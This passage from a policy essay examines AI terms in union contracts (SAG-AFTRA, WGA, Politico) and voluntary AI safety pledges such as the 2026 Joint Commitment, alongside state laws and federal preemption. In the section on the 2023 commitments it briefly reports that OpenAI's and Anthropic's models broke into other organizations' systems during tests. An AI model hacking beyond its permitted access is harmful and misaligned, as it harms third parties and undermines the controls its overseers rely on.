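The union gains bargaining power. Suppose a studio hires 300 voice actors and does not yet know which sequels, trailers or spin-offs it will make. Without a union contract, the studio has to foresee every use and describe it in 300 contracts, or negotiate with 300 lawyers. One union agreement on replicas can cover all the actors, so the union can ask for consent rules and pay in return. This requirement works much like a penalty default, because the studio has to reveal its plans or deal with a lawyer or union that will ask about them.

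The union has less leverage when a company knows exactly what it wants. A studio planning one sequel, for example, can name that sequel in a sentence and doesn't need the union.

### Video games and the 2026 contracts

SAG-AFTRA members next went on strike against video game companies in July 2024, and they approved a new agreement in July 2025 with about 95 percent in favor. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* treats the AI terms as more notable than the higher wages and new safety protocols. Companies must get consent for a replica and disclose how they will use it, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a company could use replicas of striking performers' voices to keep a game in production.

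AB 2602 took effect during the strike and may have strengthened the union's position. But the strike alone is enough to explain the result, and no evidence distinguishes the law's effect from the strike's.

The Writers Guild gained much less on AI in 2026. WGA (2026) reports that the new contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one rule on training data. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system that will produce outputs, it must give the union written notice. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. The rule doesn't give writers a veto or a guaranteed share. It also mentions only licenses, so a studio that trained its own model might not have to give notice.

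One reason is that studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so the writers had to bargain for a right they did not already have. Another is that the union had a more urgent problem, because health costs had strained its health fund. The contract directs at least $321 million in additional contributions to the fund over four years. In return, members accepted new premiums, higher deductibles and a higher earnings threshold for coverage, which rises from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027. The WGA does not say that it traded AI terms for health money, but a union can press only a limited number of demands at once. Of the 4,738 members who voted, 90.4 percent approved the contract (TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026)).

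The actors' 2026 contract addresses synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular person. AB 2602 does not cover them because it protects only identifiable individuals. Their use became a major issue after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", appeared in 2025.

According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must show that it would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this narrows the use of synthetics considerably, because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can, and producers need a union member's consent and must pay that member to use one. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value".

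If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. Suppose an actor would have earned $20,000 and the union has an even chance of successfully challenging the producer. If damages were capped at $20,000, the producer would expect to pay $10,000, so it could save money by ignoring the rule. Hiring the actor would be cheaper only if damages exceeded $40,000. An arbitrator may award that much, but the contract does not guarantee it.

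The contract passed with 91.42 percent of the vote, far more than in 2023, but turnout fell to 19.25 percent. As a share of all eligible members, yes votes fell from about 30 percent to about 18 percent, and no votes from about 8 percent to under 2 percent. Few members opposed the deal strongly enough to vote against it, but the result is weaker evidence that most members liked it.

Welk reports in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that a group of actors would regard anything short of an outright ban on synthetic performers as a failure. Others thought four years was too long to be locked into terms on a technology that changes so fast, according to Media City Groove (2026). The contract runs until June 30, 2030. The twice-yearly meetings agreed in 2023 let a union raise new problems, but they don't oblige a studio to change anything before the contract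 expires.

### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists won AI terms in their first union contract in 2024. The company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

That year the company launched "Live Summaries", which covered the Democratic convention and a vice-presidential debate, and Report-Builder, a tool that wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. Staff found that Report-Builder would invent information. When one employee asked about the lobbying of a fictional "Basket Weavers Guild", it produced a plausible report (Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*).

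The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the case reached a hearing in July 2025. On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract on both tools. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had given no proper notice or chance to bargain, and that no human had edited either tool's output. The summaries contained errors that nobody corrected. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

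That comment applies to two tools from 2024 and will soon be out of date, but the finding on notice will remain relevant. Politico would have broken the contract even if the summaries had been flawless, because it had not bargained first.

The arbitrator's ruling left the remedy to negotiation. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026)). The union's announcement mentions no payment. The agreement came 21 months after the first grievance, and one of the tools had subscribers during much of that time.

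Arbitration worked for these journalists, as it seldom does for an individual employee or customer. The union could pay for the case and challenged the tools themselves, so one ruling covered the whole newsroom. Readers also benefited from the human check, though they could not have enforced it.

The contract gave the journalists a right to notice of AI, which California's public employees failed to get by statute. In 2026 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). The same month, he signed a law requiring companies to label AI-generated performers, which informs viewers but does not give actors work or pay.

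### Workers the agreements miss

Most journalists have no such contract. CJR's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites a 2022 Pew survey in which about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union, and another 41 percent said they would join one if they could. Getting a first contract can take years. The federal labor board, which oversees union elections, could not decide cases for much of 2025 because it had too few members. No law like AB 2602 sets rules on newsroom AI tools for journalists without a union.

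The union contract for background actors protects some of them better than others. Under the 2023 terms, a producer needs a background actor's consent to use a replica and must pay for the time spent on the scan. The producer also can't count replicas toward the minimum number of union extras it must hire. If that minimum is 25 and a stadium scene needs 500 people, software can fill the other 475 places, many of which would have gone to non-union extras. If the software generates faces instead of copying real ones, the producer needs nobody's consent, and AB 2602 does not apply.

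Training data is the largest gap in both the contracts and the replica laws. A studio could train a model on thousands of performances and generate a voice that resembles no particular person. AB 2602 would not cover that voice, because nobody could identify it as theirs. Journalists can rarely opt out of having their work used for training, according to CJR. The WGA's notice rule lets the union find out about some training deals, but writers cannot withdraw scripts that have already been used to train a model.

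## What happens when a company pledge takes the place of a law?

When a company pledge takes the place of a law, nobody outside the company can enforce it. The Hollywood actors could take a broken promise to an arbitrator, and California later wrote a similar promise into law. Under a pledge alone, the public has neither an arbitrator nor a statute to turn to, so it matters a great deal whether the pledge replaces a law or adds to one.

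### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is a single page, and President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promises to:

- adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems;
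- give its own oversight staff enough authority to make the controls work;
- have an independent external auditor assess the controls;
- set up a board committee to evaluate the internal and external reports.

One of the pledge's signatories, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a text, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign. By contrast, independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a statute that carries fines.

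Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way" and "a form of protection" (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Yet the accord itself leaves room for a law, suggesting that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

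Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's sympathetic account, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), finds that the accord leaves important questions open.

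The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
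| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make a broken promise easier to spot. But the audit itself has no deadline, so a company that hires an auditor on December 31 has met the hiring deadline even if the auditor reports in 2028. The last item commits a company only to "aim" for a meeting.

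The companies also choose their own auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor asks for rules for the profession, partly because careful auditors will otherwise lose business to careless ones. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same problem while the factories chose and paid them.

The government has some informal power over the signatories. In October the task force told the companies to report rogue behavior by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An administration that buys AI services and controls chip exports can hurt a company that embarrasses it. But it can also choose not to, and the public has no way to make it act.

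The Federal Trade Commission could use existing law to treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with companies that falsely claimed to belong to the US-EU Safe Harbor. That would work against a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one, but it would work badly for a promise of "robust" controls, because a company can call almost any controls robust. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noted that he left out the FTC.

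### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Five of the six signatories had made similar promises to the previous administration. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers by attacking them, to protect the models from theft, and to publish what the models could and could not do. They intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

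One early result was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that four of the companies launched it five days after the announcement.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the rest. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76 percent, and settled the disagreements with their co-authors.

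The average company scored a little over half. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Of the five companies that went on to sign the 2026 accord, four beat the average and Nvidia fell slightly below it:

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |

The 16 companies seem to have kept the promises that customers could see and that cost little, much as Safe Harbor members published privacy policies but neglected complaints. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

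The scores may be too low or too high. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may protect its models well without describing how. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish anything. But the scoring was also lenient. Companies that made no audio or video models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and video, and Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

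The study also has no baseline. Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74 percent and other companies 41 percent, but the members may have been the companies that already did these things. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it did and whether it would have done so anyway.

High scores also did not guarantee safety. In July 2026, the two highest scorers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In response, the 2026 accord includes a specific promise about hacking, which improves on the vague language of 2023. But internal controls, like protections against theft, are hard for outsiders to see, and under the accord the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

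### California's bargain with Google

In the examples so far, Congress had no law ready to pass, but California legislators had one in 2024 and gave it up in return for a promise of money.

Assembly Bill 886 would have made the largest online platforms pay news publishers for using their articles, and made publishers spend at least 70 percent of the money on journalists and support staff. The Assembly passed it in 2023. Google opposed it and, in April 2024, tested removing links to California news sites from some users' search results. That August the bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, dropped it and announced a five-year partnership worth nearly $250 million.

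Google's new money for newsrooms came to much less than that. Google promised $55 million over five years to a new journalism fund, and taxpayers were to add $70 million. Most of the rest was Google's existing grants and money for an "AI accelerator". The Media Guild of the West, a journalists' union, condemned the deal as secretive and undemocratic.

The first-year plan was $30 million from the state and $15 million from Google. In 2025, facing a budget deficit, the state cut its share to $10 million and Google said it would match that, reducing the total from $45 million to $20 million. A year after the announcement, the fund had still not paid any newsroom. The state was the first to fall short, which shows that either party to a deal like this can change its mind. Publishers could not sue either of them, though they would have had a legal claim under the bill.

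Google also negotiated a deal in Canada, which has about as many people as California. A 2023 law there, the Online News Act, makes the largest platforms bargain with publishers but lets the regulator exempt a company that reaches acceptable agreements. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year (about US$70 million), adjusted for inflation, for its exemption. That is more than six times the average of US$11 million a year it promised to California's fund. The Canadian deal also replaces a statutory procedure with a private bargain, but the act stays in force, and Google could lose its exemption if it stops paying.

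But the Canadian law also led Meta to block news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying, and small outlets that relied on those platforms lost readers. The same might have happened in California, so Wicks had a reasonable argument for accepting less money with less risk. That argument was a weaker reason to drop the bill before any money had arrived.

### Rival ballot measures on children and chatbots

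OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media made a different kind of bargain, over the text of a proposed law. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill sponsored by Common Sense that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Common Sense responded with a ballot measure, and OpenAI filed a competing one.

On January 9, 2026, the two announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent safety audits, and banned advertising aimed at children. OpenAI committed $10 million to the campaign.

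Both sides had reasons to settle. If California voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so each side could have spent heavily and still lost. A merged measure also offered parents more than any company pledge could, because as law it would have bound OpenAI's competitors without their agreement, and a public official could have enforced it.

But the agreement did not protect any child by itself, because voters or the legislature still had to approve the text. It also let OpenAI, which the measure would regulate, help decide which protections reached the public. Voters would have seen only the compromise and could not have chosen the stricter version. Such compromises are common in legislative bargaining, but legislators, unlike OpenAI, answer to voters.

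The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 shows how such a bargain can end well. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures for a privacy measure that technology companies disliked. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law first, and lawmakers did so within about a week, on the last day he could withdraw. The act gave Californians enforceable rights but, as a concession to companies, lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

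The order of events explains much of the difference from the Google deal. Mactaggart kept his measure until the governor had signed the law, whereas Wicks gave up the bill in return for payments due over five years, which left her little to bargain with.

### What preemption changes

How much a federal pledge matters depends on what happens to state laws, which the Constitution lets Congress override. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place, or a federal ceiling, which displaces state laws on the subject, including stronger ones.

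California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A pledge gains legal force in California if the company includes it in its framework. If OpenAI's framework promised an annual outside audit and OpenAI skipped it, the attorney general could sue.

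The sponsors of the three states' laws seem comfortable with pledges on those terms. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged developers to negotiate a joint framework for slowing the pace of development, with independent verification, because government was likely to move more slowly than the technology. The sponsors said they did not view the framework "as a replacement" for government action.

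Suppose that a developer promises an outside audit and then skips it. The consequences depend on which laws surround the promise:

| Arrangement | Who can act on the skipped audit | What happens to other state duties |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge beside state laws | State officials, if a state law or the company's published framework requires the audit | They continue |
| Pledge plus a federal ceiling | Nobody, unless the broken promise was deceptive | They lapse |
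| Federal audit law as a ceiling | The federal enforcer | They lapse, unless the federal law repeats them |
| Federal audit law as a floor | Federal officials, and state officials where state law also requires the audit | They continue |

A pledge takes the place of a law only in the second row. Nothing in the Joint Commitment preempts state law, so for now the United States is in the first row.

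In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law without authority from Congress.

The 2026 proposals offered something in return for preemption. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, would have preempted state laws for three years and required developers to undergo audits. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* supports the draft's mandatory third-party audits, which it describes as the baseline for responsible development. It names Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as the draft's sponsors.

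An enforceable audit is worth much more than a promised one, but preemption also removes legal protections. The fair test is whether the replacement does the same job, which is how European judges assess union agreements. An audit checks a company's controls periodically. It does not require the company to tell the public about an accident within days, as an incident-reporting rule does, or protect an employee who reports a danger. The audit is also not entirely new, since Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a three-year preemption began in 2027 and covered the Illinois law, it would delay those audits until 2030.

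The breadth of a preemption clause matters as much as how long it lasts. A clause limited to the safety of advanced models would not affect SB 947, so the parcel driver would keep the right to human review. A clause that displaced every state law "regulating artificial intelligence" could end that right, and an audit of a model developer's security would not help a driver with a low score.

A time limit reduces the risk, because state laws would revive after three years unless Congress acted again. Audits from those years would also give legislators evidence, if enough of the findings were public. However, companies would by then have built their compliance around a single federal rule and would lobby hard to keep it.

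A Senate draft followed in September. Later House plans moved toward a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. That would remove most of the danger, but also much of what companies want, since they would still face different rules in different states. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again.

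### Do pledges lead to laws?

The main defense of pledges is that they can be made quickly. The Joint Commitment took about a week from Zuckerberg's dinner conversation to the signing, and its first deadlines fall three months later. The EU's AI Act took more than five years from the Commission's proposal to the first power to fine model developers. But the Joint Commitment was quick partly because it required little of the companies. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

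Another defense of pledges is that they can lead to laws. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a cycle in which companies work out how to meet a voluntary goal, the workable methods become industry best practice, and legislators make them binding if too few companies adopt them. Best practice can also help people sue for negligence before any legislation passes, because a company that ignores what its competitors do looks careless.

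American courts have long used industry practice this way, but not as conclusive evidence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. An AI developer could therefore keep every promise in the accord and still lose a negligence case. That helps people who can prove an injury, provided that no federal law preempts their claims.

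The record since 2023 partly supports the idea that law follows company pledges. Three months after the first commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress passed no replacement. Only the states wrote lasting safety rules for frontier developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires them to publish and follow safety plans like those leading companies already had.

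Legislators may have found it easier to require practices that companies had shown to be workable, as Wildeford's cycle predicts. Or the pledges may have defined what seemed reasonable, so that anything stricter looked extreme. Both could be true, and the evidence can't show how much each mattered, because no state legislated without the pledges already in place. Even if the pledges did make stricter rules look extreme, SB 53 improved on a pledge because it bound every large developer and gave officials something to enforce.

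At the federal level, the pledges have so far led mostly to more pledges. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent leads to a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed another set, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The 2023 commitments were supposed to last only until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress has not passed it. The 2026 accord sets no date by which its promises should become law.
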